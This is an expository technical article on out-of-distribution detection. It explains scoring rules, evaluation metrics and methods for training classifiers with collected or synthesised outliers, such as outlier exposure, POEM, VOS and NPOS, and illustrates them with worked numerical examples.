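# Synthetic outliers for training image and text classifiers, and whether text prompts can specify them

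## Out-of-distribution detection and training with outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution a classifier learned from. An image classifier for a hundred kinds of object will sooner or later meet a hundred-and-first. It has no correct label for that picture, and the useful response is to flag it for a person or for some cautious fallback. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). Everything else is OOD, which here nearly always means an input from a class the classifier never learned. (A blurred photograph of a known class has also shifted away from the training data, but there one usually wants the right label, not an alarm.)

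One way to build a better detector is to show the classifier some out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, called outliers, during training. Researchers either collect outliers, often from the web, or generate them. Image generators could produce them from written prompts, but *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argues that the most useful outliers, those at the edge of the training data, are especially hard to describe because people don't know what they look like. The paper's method, DREAM-OOD, therefore doesn't rely on written descriptions of the outliers. Judging the paper's claim requires knowing how a detector works, how its performance is measured, and how training with outliers affects it.

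### Why classifiers are confident about unknown classes

A classifier with K classes outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving K probabilities that add up to one. None of the K outputs represents "none of these", and the network is trained only to put probability on the correct class.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs, the network may confidently assign it to one of the two classes, although it looks like neither. In a similar experiment, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard small image network, on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs largely overlapped with the cats in the network's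 feature space because the three-class task hadn't required the features that tell the two apart. A detector that measured distance in that space did barely better than chance.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that as an input moves outwards in almost any direction, the probability a common ReLU network gives to one class tends to 1. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into finitely many regions and every logit is a linear function plus a constant within each region. An input moving outwards eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, where the gaps between the logits grow with distance. The theorem needs unbounded inputs, and they point out that it does not directly cover images because pixel values are bounded, so the evidence for images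 is experimental.

Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, traces the overconfidence to the closed-world assumption behind ordinary training, that test inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. Training under this assumption does not penalise a decision boundary that assigns a class far more of the input space than its training examples support.

### A score, a threshold and the energy

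Turning a classifier into an OOD detector requires a score for each input and a threshold. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, and inputs that score below the threshold are labeled OOD. The threshold is usually set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID data. This requires no OOD examples, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how many OOD inputs the detector accepts.

The softmax discards information that can be useful. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to work with the raw logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ through the energy score

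$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

where a higher energy means an input less like the training data.

With three classes, the confident logits (8, 1, 0) have exponentials of about 2981, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 2984.7. The energy is −8.00 and the largest softmax probability is 0.999. For the flat logits (1, 1, 1), the sum is 8.15, the energy is −2.10 and the largest probability is one third. Both scores therefore rate the first set as more confident. Subtracting 5 from every logit in the first set gives (3, −4, −5). This raises the energy to −3.00, because energy depends on how large the logits are, but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Liu and colleagues show a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 test image and a photograph of a house number got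 top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, with energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

They justify the energy score by treating energy as a proxy for how improbable the input is, but the connection is loose. Adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy without changing the class probabilities or the ordinary training loss, so the loss alone does not determine the level of the energy. The score's performance is a better argument for using it.

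### FPR95 and AUROC

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 5 OOD images by energy. Of the ID images, 19 have energies between −12 and −6, and one has an energy of −3. The OOD images have energies of −8, −5, −4, −2 and −1. A threshold of −6 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, the required 95%, and one of the five OOD images, the one at −8. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at this threshold, here 20%, and lower is better.

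AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random ID input. The example has 5 OOD images and 20 ID images, which make 100 pairs. The OOD image at −8 scores higher than 12 ID images, those at −5 and −4 each score higher than 19, and the other two score higher than all 20. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 90 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 90%. Chance would give 50%.

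On the CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0% by replacing the softmax score with energy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, FPR95 fell less, from 80.4% to 73.6%. These are still poor detectors. Li and colleagues measured 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard thousand-class dataset, and found that scores using the logits accepted over 60% of OOD inputs on average.

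They don't think a better formula will help, because such scores measure uncertainty about which label is right, not about whether any label is right. A photograph that contains objects from two known classes makes the network uncertain, even though it is ordinary ID data. When they tested how well the scores separated such photographs from OOD images, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

### Outlier exposure

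If the network has no reason to learn what unknown inputs look like, one can give it a reason. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the training loss. The first term asks for the right label on ID data, as always. The second asks for a uniform prediction, 1/K on every class, on a set of outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)\right]$$

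Here $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers (0.5 in the image experiments). An outlier with the confident logits (8, 1, 0) has a loss of 5.00 under the second term, compared with 1.10 for flat logits, which is the minimum for three classes.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" fine-tuned classifiers of small photographs for ten epochs, using outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set scraped from the web. The share of ID inputs that raised a false alarm when the detector caught 95% of OOD inputs fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. The paper calls this rate FPR95, but later papers define FPR95 the other way round, so the figures can't be compared with theirs. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers cut false alarms from 42.4% to 4.9%, measured with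 90% of OOD inputs caught.

The training outliers did not have to resemble those seen at test time. Training a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers made it better at flagging emojis as out-of-distribution.

The second common form acts on the energy. Liu and colleagues penalised ID inputs whose energy rose above one margin and outliers whose energy fell below another, which left two margins to tune. With the same outlier data this gave an FPR95 of 47.6% on CIFAR-100, against 58.1% for the uniform loss. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, replaced the margins with a logistic loss, the one that DREAM-OOD later took over. A small network $\phi$ maps the energy to a probability that the input is ID, and the loss is the ordinary one for a two-way classifier:

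$$p_{\text{ID}}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E(x))}}, \qquad L_{\text{ood}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_{\text{ID}}(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\left[-\log\left(1-p_{\text{ID}}(x)\right)\right]$$

The full objective is the classification loss plus $\beta L_{\text{ood}}$. At test time, $p_{\text{ID}}$ is the score. Du and colleagues call the loss hyperparameter-free because the formula for $L_{\text{ood}}$ contains no hyperparameters, but its weight $\beta$ still has to be chosen.

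The uniform and logistic losses push an outlier's logits toward different values. If $\phi$ is the identity, an outlier with logits (1, 1, 1) is already at the minimum of the uniform loss, but its energy of −2.10 gives it an 89% probability of being ID, so the logistic loss keeps pushing its logits down. At (−3, −3, −3), the energy is 1.90 and the probability is 13%. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) still trains with the logistic loss, using a target of 1 for ID samples and 0 for synthetic outliers.

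Li and colleagues tried simply adding an "other" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines. The classifier detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also found that outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most unknown classes but reduced its accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%. Apparently, training a network to be unsure about many images also makes it less sure about some it should recognise.

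### What collected outliers cost

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that somebody has to scrape, curate or download the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 of the 80 million images did nearly as well as the larger sample they normally used. Variety mattered more than volume, since a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, argue that the network learns little from most randomly drawn outliers, which is part of the case for using outliers close to the training data.

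The outliers can also overlap with the known classes. A web scrape of everyday photographs will contain cats, and if "cat" is a known class, training on those images as outliers makes the network less confident about cats while the rest of the training makes it more confident. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from the Tiny Images set, and every ImageNet-1K image from the 22,000-class version of ImageNet that they used for larger pictures. This was feasible because these are public collections with known contents. In a specialised field such as medical imaging, there may be no large, varied pool of outliers, let alone one free of known classes.

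Generating outliers would avoid the need to collect real ones, but early results were discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues tried noisy copies of training images, but the network memorised the noise. They also tried a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary. With these examples, the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-100 fell only from 66.6% to 66.2%. Fine-tuning that same network on real outliers lowered the rate to 49.0%.

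### From a prompt to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

A text-to-image diffusion model conditions its denoising on a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, the model behind DREAM-OOD, was trained on 5 billion pairs of images and captions. Its text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors, or embeddings, in a shared space where an image lies close to a fitting caption. The encoder turns a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a hen" into vectors that guide every denoising step. The image generator receives these vectors rather than the words, so it can also generate an image from a vector that no prompt produced.

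### The two standard test beds

Two set-ups recur in the literature on generated outliers, and Du and colleagues use both in the DREAM-OOD experiments. In the first, the classifier learns ImageNet-100, a random 100 of the ImageNet-1K classes. The OOD inputs are 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, 50 scene categories from SUN, 50 more from Places, and all of Textures, a collection of surfaces and patterns. None of these categories occurs in ImageNet-1K. In the second, the classifier learns CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the OOD inputs are house numbers from SVHN, scenes from Places365, LSUN and iSUN, and Textures again.

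Du and colleagues report these averages for four post hoc scores, which are computed from a trained classifier without retraining. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class mean in feature space, adjusted for how the features vary. The k-NN score is the distance to the k-th nearest training embedding.

| Score | ImageNet-100: FPR95 / AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 / AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
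| Largest softmax probability | 48.08 / 90.01 | 80.15 / 76.45 |
| Energy | 48.68 / 89.46 | 80.19 / 77.07 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.55 / 72.42 | 68.45 / 80.92 |
| k-NN distance | 41.38 / 91.20 | 74.25 / 79.51 |

The energy score no longer has the advantage here that it had in the 2020 experiments, and the Mahalanobis score is the worst of the four on one test bed and the best on the other. A method's gain therefore depends considerably on the baseline and data used for comparison. The OOD sets also need checking, since *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that the supposedly unknown part of one widely used benchmark contains a trained class. Even when the sets are clean, an average can hide large differences between them. On ImageNet-100, the k-NN score accepts 12.9% of the Textures images as in-distribution and 65.8% of those from Places.

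## Why outliers near the boundary teach more

Ming and colleagues hold that a classifier learns most from outliers close to "the boundary". The phrase is common in this literature, but it can refer to any of three different surfaces, and an outlier close to one can be far from the others.

### Three boundaries

The sparse edge of the training data is where training examples thin out. Its location depends on the data and the space used to measure density, not on a classifier's predictions. The class boundary is where a classifier's prediction changes from one known class to another. The ID/OOD boundary separates the inputs a detector accepts from those it rejects, so its location depends on the chosen score and threshold.

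In a two-dimensional example, two classes are round Gaussian clouds centred at (−4, 0) and (4, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. A circle of radius 2.45 around each centre holds 95% of that class, and these circles can represent the sparse edge. The class boundary is the vertical line through the origin. The origin is four standard deviations from either centre, well outside the data.

Suppose a detector uses the largest softmax probability of the best possible classifier and accepts 95% of the training data. It rejects a vertical strip between −2.36 and 2.36 and accepts everything else, including (−7, 0), which is three standard deviations to the left of the left-hand class's mean, and even (−1000, 0). Training on an outlier at the origin would not improve this detector, because it already rejects that point. Training on an outlier at (−7, 0) would improve it, although that point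 is far from the class boundary.

If the two centres move in to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the class boundary runs through the densest part of the training data, and points generated there as outliers would be ordinary ID examples.

Ming and colleagues use "boundary" to mean the ID/OOD boundary. Methods that sample from low-density regions, such as DREAM-OOD, target the sparse edge. These meanings are sometimes confused. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that edits training images into outliers. It supports its preference for near outliers partly with a finding that data near the decision boundary make a classifier harder to attack, but that finding is about classification, so it concerns the boundary between classes.

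### POEM: choosing outliers by a boundary score

Before researchers generated near outliers with diffusion models, they searched for them in large collections, a process called outlier mining. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) mined outliers greedily. They gave the classifier an extra output for "outlier". Before each epoch (one round of training), they ranked 400,000 random outliers by that output and trained on 100,000 from the low end of the ranking, where the images look most like ID data. Ming and colleagues later aimed to beat NTOM, the version without adversarial training, with POEM.

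POEM ranks outliers by a boundary score,

$$G(x) = -|f(x)|$$

where $f(x)$ is the log-odds that $x$ is an outlier. At $f = 0$ the input is equally likely to be ID or an outlier, and $G$ reaches its maximum of 0. At $f = 3$ the probability of an outlier is 95% and $G$ is −3. At $f = -3$ the probability is 5% and $G$ is again −3, so the score passes over images that look plainly ID as well as images that look plainly foreign. A greedy ranking has no such protection, since the images most like the training data come first.

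The true $f$ is unknown. POEM estimates it as $w^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features just before the classifier's output layer, and it keeps a whole probability distribution over the weights $w$ instead of one best guess. This is Bayesian linear regression. The regression targets are 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior on $w$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. With the stored feature vectors as the columns of $\Phi$ and their targets in $y$, the updated distribution is

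$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sigma^{-2}\Sigma_p^{-1}\Phi y,\ \Sigma_p^{-1}\right), \qquad \Sigma_p = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

Suppose the model has a single feature and both variances are 1. After one outlier with feature value 1 and one ID image with value −1, $\Sigma_p$ is 3, so $w$ has mean 2 and variance 0.33. After ten of each, the mean is 2.86 and the variance is 0.05. With many features, the distribution of $w$ narrows in directions that the stored images cover well and stays wide in the others.

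Thompson sampling uses that remaining width. At the start of each epoch, POEM draws one $w$ from the distribution, scores a pool of 400,000 outliers as if this $w$ were correct, and keeps the 50,000 with the highest scores. An image in a poorly covered direction gets a different score with each draw, so POEM may eventually select it, whereas a greedy rule that relies on one estimate can leave it out every time.

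The network then trains for one epoch on the ID data and the selected outliers, using the energy loss with two margins. Training changes the features, so POEM recomputes the distribution from the features of the last four epochs and draws from it again. The newly chosen outliers tend to lie between the ID data and the outliers chosen earlier, and the estimated boundary moves closer to the ID data.

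With a shrunken version of ImageNet as the outlier pool, Ming and colleagues report these FPR95 averages over six OOD sets:

| Selection of outliers | Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Energy | 4.62 | 19.25 |
| Greedy (NTOM) | Extra class | 4.38 | 19.96 |
| POEM | Extra class | 2.81 | 17.11 |
| POEM | Energy | 2.54 | 15.14 |

POEM cuts FPR95 relative to greedy mining by 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.2% on CIFAR-100. Some of that comes from its better loss, since the reductions fall to 36% and 14% when both methods use the extra-class loss. The cleanest comparison is between random and POEM selection with the same energy loss, where POEM still cuts FPR95 by about a fifth on CIFAR-100. Tripling the number of random outliers hardly lowered FPR95 (to 19.19%), so quantity does not explain the gain.

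Greedy mining did slightly worse on CIFAR-100 than random selection, although the two were trained with different losses. Halving POEM's pool lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 99.40% to 99.29%, so Ming and colleagues call the method insensitive to pool size. But halving the pool also raised FPR95 from 2.54% to 4.23%, about the same as with greedy mining.

The released CIFAR-100 model accepts 49.9% of the LSUN scenes when they are cropped to size but none when they are shrunk to size, a difference the averages don't show. The training outliers were also shrunken photographs, so the model may have learned to recognise traces of shrinking.

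### How much the sample-complexity arguments prove

Ming and colleagues back the method with a theorem. ID features follow a Gaussian around $\mu$ and outliers follow one around $-\mu$, and the two means are many standard deviations apart. The classifier is a flat boundary through the origin, and its direction is half the difference between the average ID feature and the average outlier. With unit variance, $r = \|\mu\|$, $d$ features and $n$ examples of each kind, both error rates are $1 - \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative normal distribution. If the selected outliers have an average $|f|$ of at most $\epsilon$, then with high probability

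$$z \ \ge\ \frac{r^2 - r^{3/2} - \epsilon/2}{2\sqrt{(d+1)/n + r^2}}$$

A smaller $\epsilon$, meaning outliers nearer the boundary, raises this lower bound on $z$ and so lowers the guaranteed error for the same number of examples.

The effect is tiny, though, and doesn't explain POEM's results. The proof assumes $\epsilon \le 1$, and at $r = 10$ the numerator is $68.4 - \epsilon/2$, so going from $\epsilon = 1$ to $\epsilon = 0$ raises it by less than 1%. The theorem also compares only values of $\epsilon$, not mined outliers with random ones. In this model random outliers would be better, because their average lies near $-\mu$ and helps determine the right direction, whereas outliers from the plane midway between the two means add only noise.

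Chen and colleagues have a more convincing model. Their ID data form one Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, and the detector is a ball that has to be centred on it. Outliers just outside the cloud, on all sides, help locate the centre because a misplaced ball would contain some of them. Very distant outliers do not help locate it, because they fall outside the ball whether it is placed well or badly. ID examples mistakenly included in the outlier set are harmful because they count against the well-placed ball.

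Mining here means keeping only outliers within a certain range of distances from a first estimate of the centre. For one choice of the margin between ID and OOD data, this reduces the number of ID examples needed from the order of $d^{3/4}$ to the order of $\sqrt{d}$. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a reduction from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the supply of outliers to mine from may have to be exponentially large, unless they are spread evenly around the cloud.

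### RODEO's two Gaussian theorems

Mirzaei and colleagues separate the distance of the outliers from their direction. In their model, ID data surround the origin, the outliers used in training surround a point $a'$, and the outliers met at test time surround a different point $a$, all with unit variance. A classifier trained on equal numbers of ID examples and training outliers does best with a flat boundary halfway between the origin and $a'$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$, and an attacker can shift each input by a distance $\delta$, the two error rates at test time add up to

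$$\left[1-\Phi\left(\tfrac{\|a'\|}{2}-\delta\right)\right] + \left[1-\Phi\left(\|a\|\cos\theta-\tfrac{\|a'\|}{2}-\delta\right)\right]$$

The left-hand term counts rejected ID inputs, and the right-hand term counts accepted outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, for small attacks, the sum of the two terms grows as the training outliers move outwards, provided the training outliers start at least as far out as the test outliers.

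With no attack and test outliers at distance 3 in the same direction, the formula gives:

| Distance of training outliers | Boundary at | ID rejected | Outliers accepted | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 25.1% |

Training on far outliers puts the boundary in the wrong place, through the middle of the test outliers. The theorem does not cover the row for distance 2, but that row shows that outliers can also be too near.

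In practice, the user resets a detector's threshold after training so that it accepts 95% of ID data. Here that would put all three boundaries at 1.64, and all three detectors would accept the same 8.8% of the test outliers. The training outliers' distance therefore makes no difference to FPR95 or AUROC in this model. It can matter in a real network only because outliers there also affect the features the network learns and the shape of its boundary, and the model includes neither. The model also has only one cloud of ID data, with no classes to tell apart.

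The theorem about direction still holds when the threshold is reset. Suppose the clouds shrink almost to points, and the test outliers lie at distance $\alpha$ from the ID data in whichever direction is worst for the detector. If the training outliers form one cluster, the worst direction is on the opposite side of the ID data from that cluster. The detector accepts every outlier there, so its error on a balanced test set is 50%. If the training outliers instead cover all directions at distance $\alpha$, the best boundary is a sphere of radius $\alpha/2$, and the error is zero. Zero error is an ideal because covering every direction, though easy in a plane, is infeasible in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions.

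Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) give a different argument for variety in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*. Adding new classes to an outlier set rules out some of the detectors that fitted the original set, so the worst remaining detector can't be worse than before. This shows only that an upper limit on the error does not rise, not that the error falls. In their example, which has three ID classes in a plane, a detector trained with ten clusters of outliers overfits to them, and one trained with a thousand does better.

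### Replacing the outlier set

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested on images how detection depends on the outliers' distance from the training data. Two earlier detectors built to withstand attacks, ALOE and ATD, train with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects (not the Tiny Images scrape). Mirzaei and colleagues replaced these outliers with house numbers from SVHN, handwritten digits from MNIST, or Gaussian noise, and changed nothing else. The detectors became notably worse at telling CIFAR-10 images from the very similar CIFAR-100 images, particularly under attack.

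They attribute the decline to distance, but the swap also changes variety, since digits come in ten kinds and noise contains no objects. The experiment shows that the choice of outlier set matters a great deal, but not which property is responsible.

In a related comparison, each CIFAR-10 class in turn was the only ID class and the other nine were OOD. With the paper's own training procedure, ImageNet outliers gave an AUROC of 87.3% (69.3% under attack), compared with 64.4% (15.2% under attack) for Gaussian noise.

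Two other outlier sets in that comparison were meant to be nearer than ImageNet, and both did worse. Blends of ImageNet pictures with training images gave 59.4% without an attack. Imitations of the training images, from a diffusion model whose training had stopped early, gave 29.5%, which is far below chance and lower than even the result for noise. A plausible reason is that many of these images were still effectively ID, so the detector learned to reject images it should accept.

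### What makes an outlier informative

An informative outlier should be near the training data, differ from the other outliers, and not be ID. Mirzaei and colleagues propose much the same criteria, and *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a key remaining challenge to sample outliers that are diverse, representative and distinct from ID data. The criteria are hard to meet together because each is easiest to meet at the expense of another.

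Chen and colleagues measured the conflict between being near and not being ID. They skipped a fraction $q$ of the outliers at the ID-like end of their ranking before selecting any, and recorded FPR95 on unaltered OOD images:

| ID data | $q=0$ | $q=0.125$ | $q=0.25$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.75$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 0.07 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 2.11 | 2.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.24 | 1.69 | 2.34 | 4.03 | 5.35 |
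| CIFAR-100 | 44.38 | 26.91 | 32.43 | 32.30 | 38.56 |

The outliers came from Tiny Images, which has little in common with the house numbers in SVHN, so the nearest outliers worked best for that dataset. Tiny Images does contain near-duplicates of CIFAR images, and for CIFAR-100 the nearest outliers were the worst. When Chen and colleagues switched to an ImageNet pool with far fewer near-duplicates, $q = 0$ became the best setting on all three. These comparisons are better evidence for near outliers than the replacement experiment, because the pool and training method stay fixed while the position in the ranking changes. They also show how abruptly the benefit reverses once the outliers include known classes. Someone who generates outliers makes the same choice through a different setting, such as the variance of the noise in DREAM-OOD.

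Part of the conflict comes from treating nearness as a single quantity. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out that "near" has no model-independent definition, and they split nearness into visual and semantic similarity. They define a near-OOD image as one that looks like the training data but has different content. To find such images, they measure visual similarity by comparing network features and semantic similarity by how much several classifiers disagree. If one classifier confidently predicts "cat" and another "dog", the image probably belongs to neither class. If both assign the two classes equal probability, it may just be an ambiguous ID image. Under this definition, an outlier can look arbitrarily similar to the training data as long as its content is new. How well the method works depends on whether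 the classifiers disagree about unfamiliar content.

Even a genuine near outlier shares many features with some known class, and the usual training target of equal probability for every class penalises the network for responding to those features. *AOE* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this target suppresses predictions too strongly. It proposes dividing the network's own logits for the outlier by a temperature above 1 and using the softmax of the result as the target. For logits of (8, 1, 0) and a temperature of 4, the target is 76%, 13% and 10% instead of a third each. The argument is about labels, not distance, but it suggests that some of the harm done by very near outliers may come from how they are labelled.

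Nearness also trades off against variety, because a limited number of outliers can't both cluster near the edge of the data and cover everything beyond it. However, *BootOOD* (2025) warns that a classifier that must accommodate many kinds of outlier can lose accuracy on its known classes, and that even a carefully chosen outlier set may miss the fine distinctions needed for near-OOD inputs.

How strongly to favour near outliers therefore depends on which inputs the detector will receive. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with natural images as outliers, detection of MNIST digits did not improve, probably because digits look so unlike natural images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* targets near-OOD classes, and its results on the usual far-OOD sets are competitive but not the best. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ASH, a post hoc score that needs no outliers,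 has a higher AUROC on Textures, and the plain energy score is slightly ahead on Places365.

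## Generating outliers as feature vectors

A method that generates outliers near the training data has to find the edge of that data and produce something just beyond it. This is hard with images because even a 32 by 32 colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values. Most methods in this section therefore generate a feature vector instead, usually the kind that enters the classifier's output layer. The earliest method generated images, and its difficulties help explain the switch.

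### A GAN that aims for the edge

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, so its images come to resemble the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a term that rewards the generator for images the classifier is unsure about:

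$$\min_G \max_D\ \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(y|x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's probability that $x$ is real, $U$ gives every class the same probability, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The KL divergence equals the uniform loss from outlier exposure minus the constant $\log K$, so the generator's KL penalty is 3.90 for an image with logits (8, 1, 0) and zero for one with equal logits. Training alternates between the classifier and the GAN, and the classifier also minimises the KL term on the generated images.

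The discriminator keeps the images close to the training data while the KL term pushes them away from its dense parts, so they should end up at the sparse edge. But this works only if the classifier already has low confidence outside the data. An ordinary classifier has low confidence near the class boundary and often high confidence far from it, so early in training the KL term should pull the generator toward the class boundary instead.

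Lee and colleagues showed in two dimensions that the points generated by their GAN surround the data. But Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that the classifier in that demonstration had already trained on outliers, which the GAN was supposed to supply. When Vernekar and colleagues started from an untrained classifier, the GAN needed a lot of tuning to produce points near the data, and even then it left parts of the data's edge uncovered. They attribute this to the loss, which rewards low confidence without requiring the points to spread along the whole edge.

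Even covering the edge might not be enough. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) states the hope behind the method, that uncertainty learned at the edge will spread to everything beyond it. Vernekar and colleagues tested this with two Gaussian classes and outliers placed all around them. The classifier trained with the uniform loss was still highly confident about many distant points, whereas one with an extra "reject" class classified them as OOD. Lee and colleagues saw uncertainty spread in their example, but their outliers filled a box around the data instead of following its edge.

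On images, Lee and colleagues reduced the share of LSUN scenes that a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted from 86.0% to 60.9%, but they chose their settings using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. Later results varied widely. In the VOS experiments on CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 37.3% for the GAN with one network and 83.7% with another. The plain energy score did better with both networks, at 33.0% and 27.4%.

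### VOS: the tails of a Gaussian

VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, assumes that the features $z$ of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. During training it keeps a queue of recent features for each class, 1,000 of them in the main experiments, and estimates

$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\hat\mu_k)(z_i-\hat\mu_k)^\top$$

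VOS then draws 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian and keeps the least likely one. The output layer turns this vector into logits, which are used to compute an energy. The logistic loss trains the network to separate the energies of these outliers from those of real training images. As the features change, VOS updates the Gaussians and samples again.

The least likely samples from a Gaussian stand out less in high dimensions than in two. In two dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 samples lies about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean, well outside the bulk of the data. With 512 features, a typical sample lies about 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 lies at about 25.3, only 12% farther. If the features of real images have somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian, some training images can easily lie farther out than the synthetic outliers.

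Du and colleagues compared VOS with other sources of outliers for an object detector, a network that locates and labels objects in an image. VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for the GAN and 90.2% for real outlier images. Adding noise to the features of known objects gave only 68.0%. But vectors of Gaussian noise that were not fitted to the data gave 86.0%, so most of VOS's performance here did not depend on finding the edge of the classes.

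### NPOS: noise around isolated training examples

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, dropped the Gaussian model of the classes. Their method, NPOS, computes the k-NN distance of every training embedding and selects those with the largest distances, on the assumption that an isolated embedding lies at the edge. Around each selected embedding $z_i$ it draws several candidates

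$$v = z_i + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

and keeps the candidate with the largest k-NN distance from the training data. A small network then learns to separate these outliers from real embeddings, working on the embeddings directly and not on their energies.

The two sampling rules can disagree completely. Suppose a class has nine training embeddings in a plane. Four form a cluster on the right, at (4, ±0.5) and (5, ±0.5), four form its mirror image on the left, and one lies at the origin.

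VOS fits a Gaussian centred on the origin, with standard deviations of 4.27 horizontally and 0.47 vertically. Its outliers lie near an ellipse that extends 18.3 horizontally and 2.0 vertically from the origin in each direction. Because the fitted density peaks at the origin, VOS treats the nearly empty middle of the class as the most typical part and almost never places an outlier there.

With $k=2$, NPOS compares the distance from each embedding to its second-nearest neighbour. This distance is 1 for every clustered embedding and 4.03 for the one at the origin, so NPOS selects the origin. If the noise produces the candidates (0, 1) and (1, 0), their second-nearest training embeddings are 4.03 and 3.04 away, so NPOS keeps the farther candidate, (0, 1).

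That outlier is only 1 away from a real training embedding, the same as the spacing inside the clusters. The rule doesn't detect this because it measures the distance to the second neighbour. Tao and colleagues tested values of $k$ from 100 to 500, so an NPOS outlier could sit among dozens of unusual but genuine training images. *OVOR* (2024), which applies outlier synthesis to a classifier that learns its classes in stages, notes that NPOS can produce outliers inside the training data. It recommends a loss that grows more slowly for large errors, to limit the damage these outliers do.

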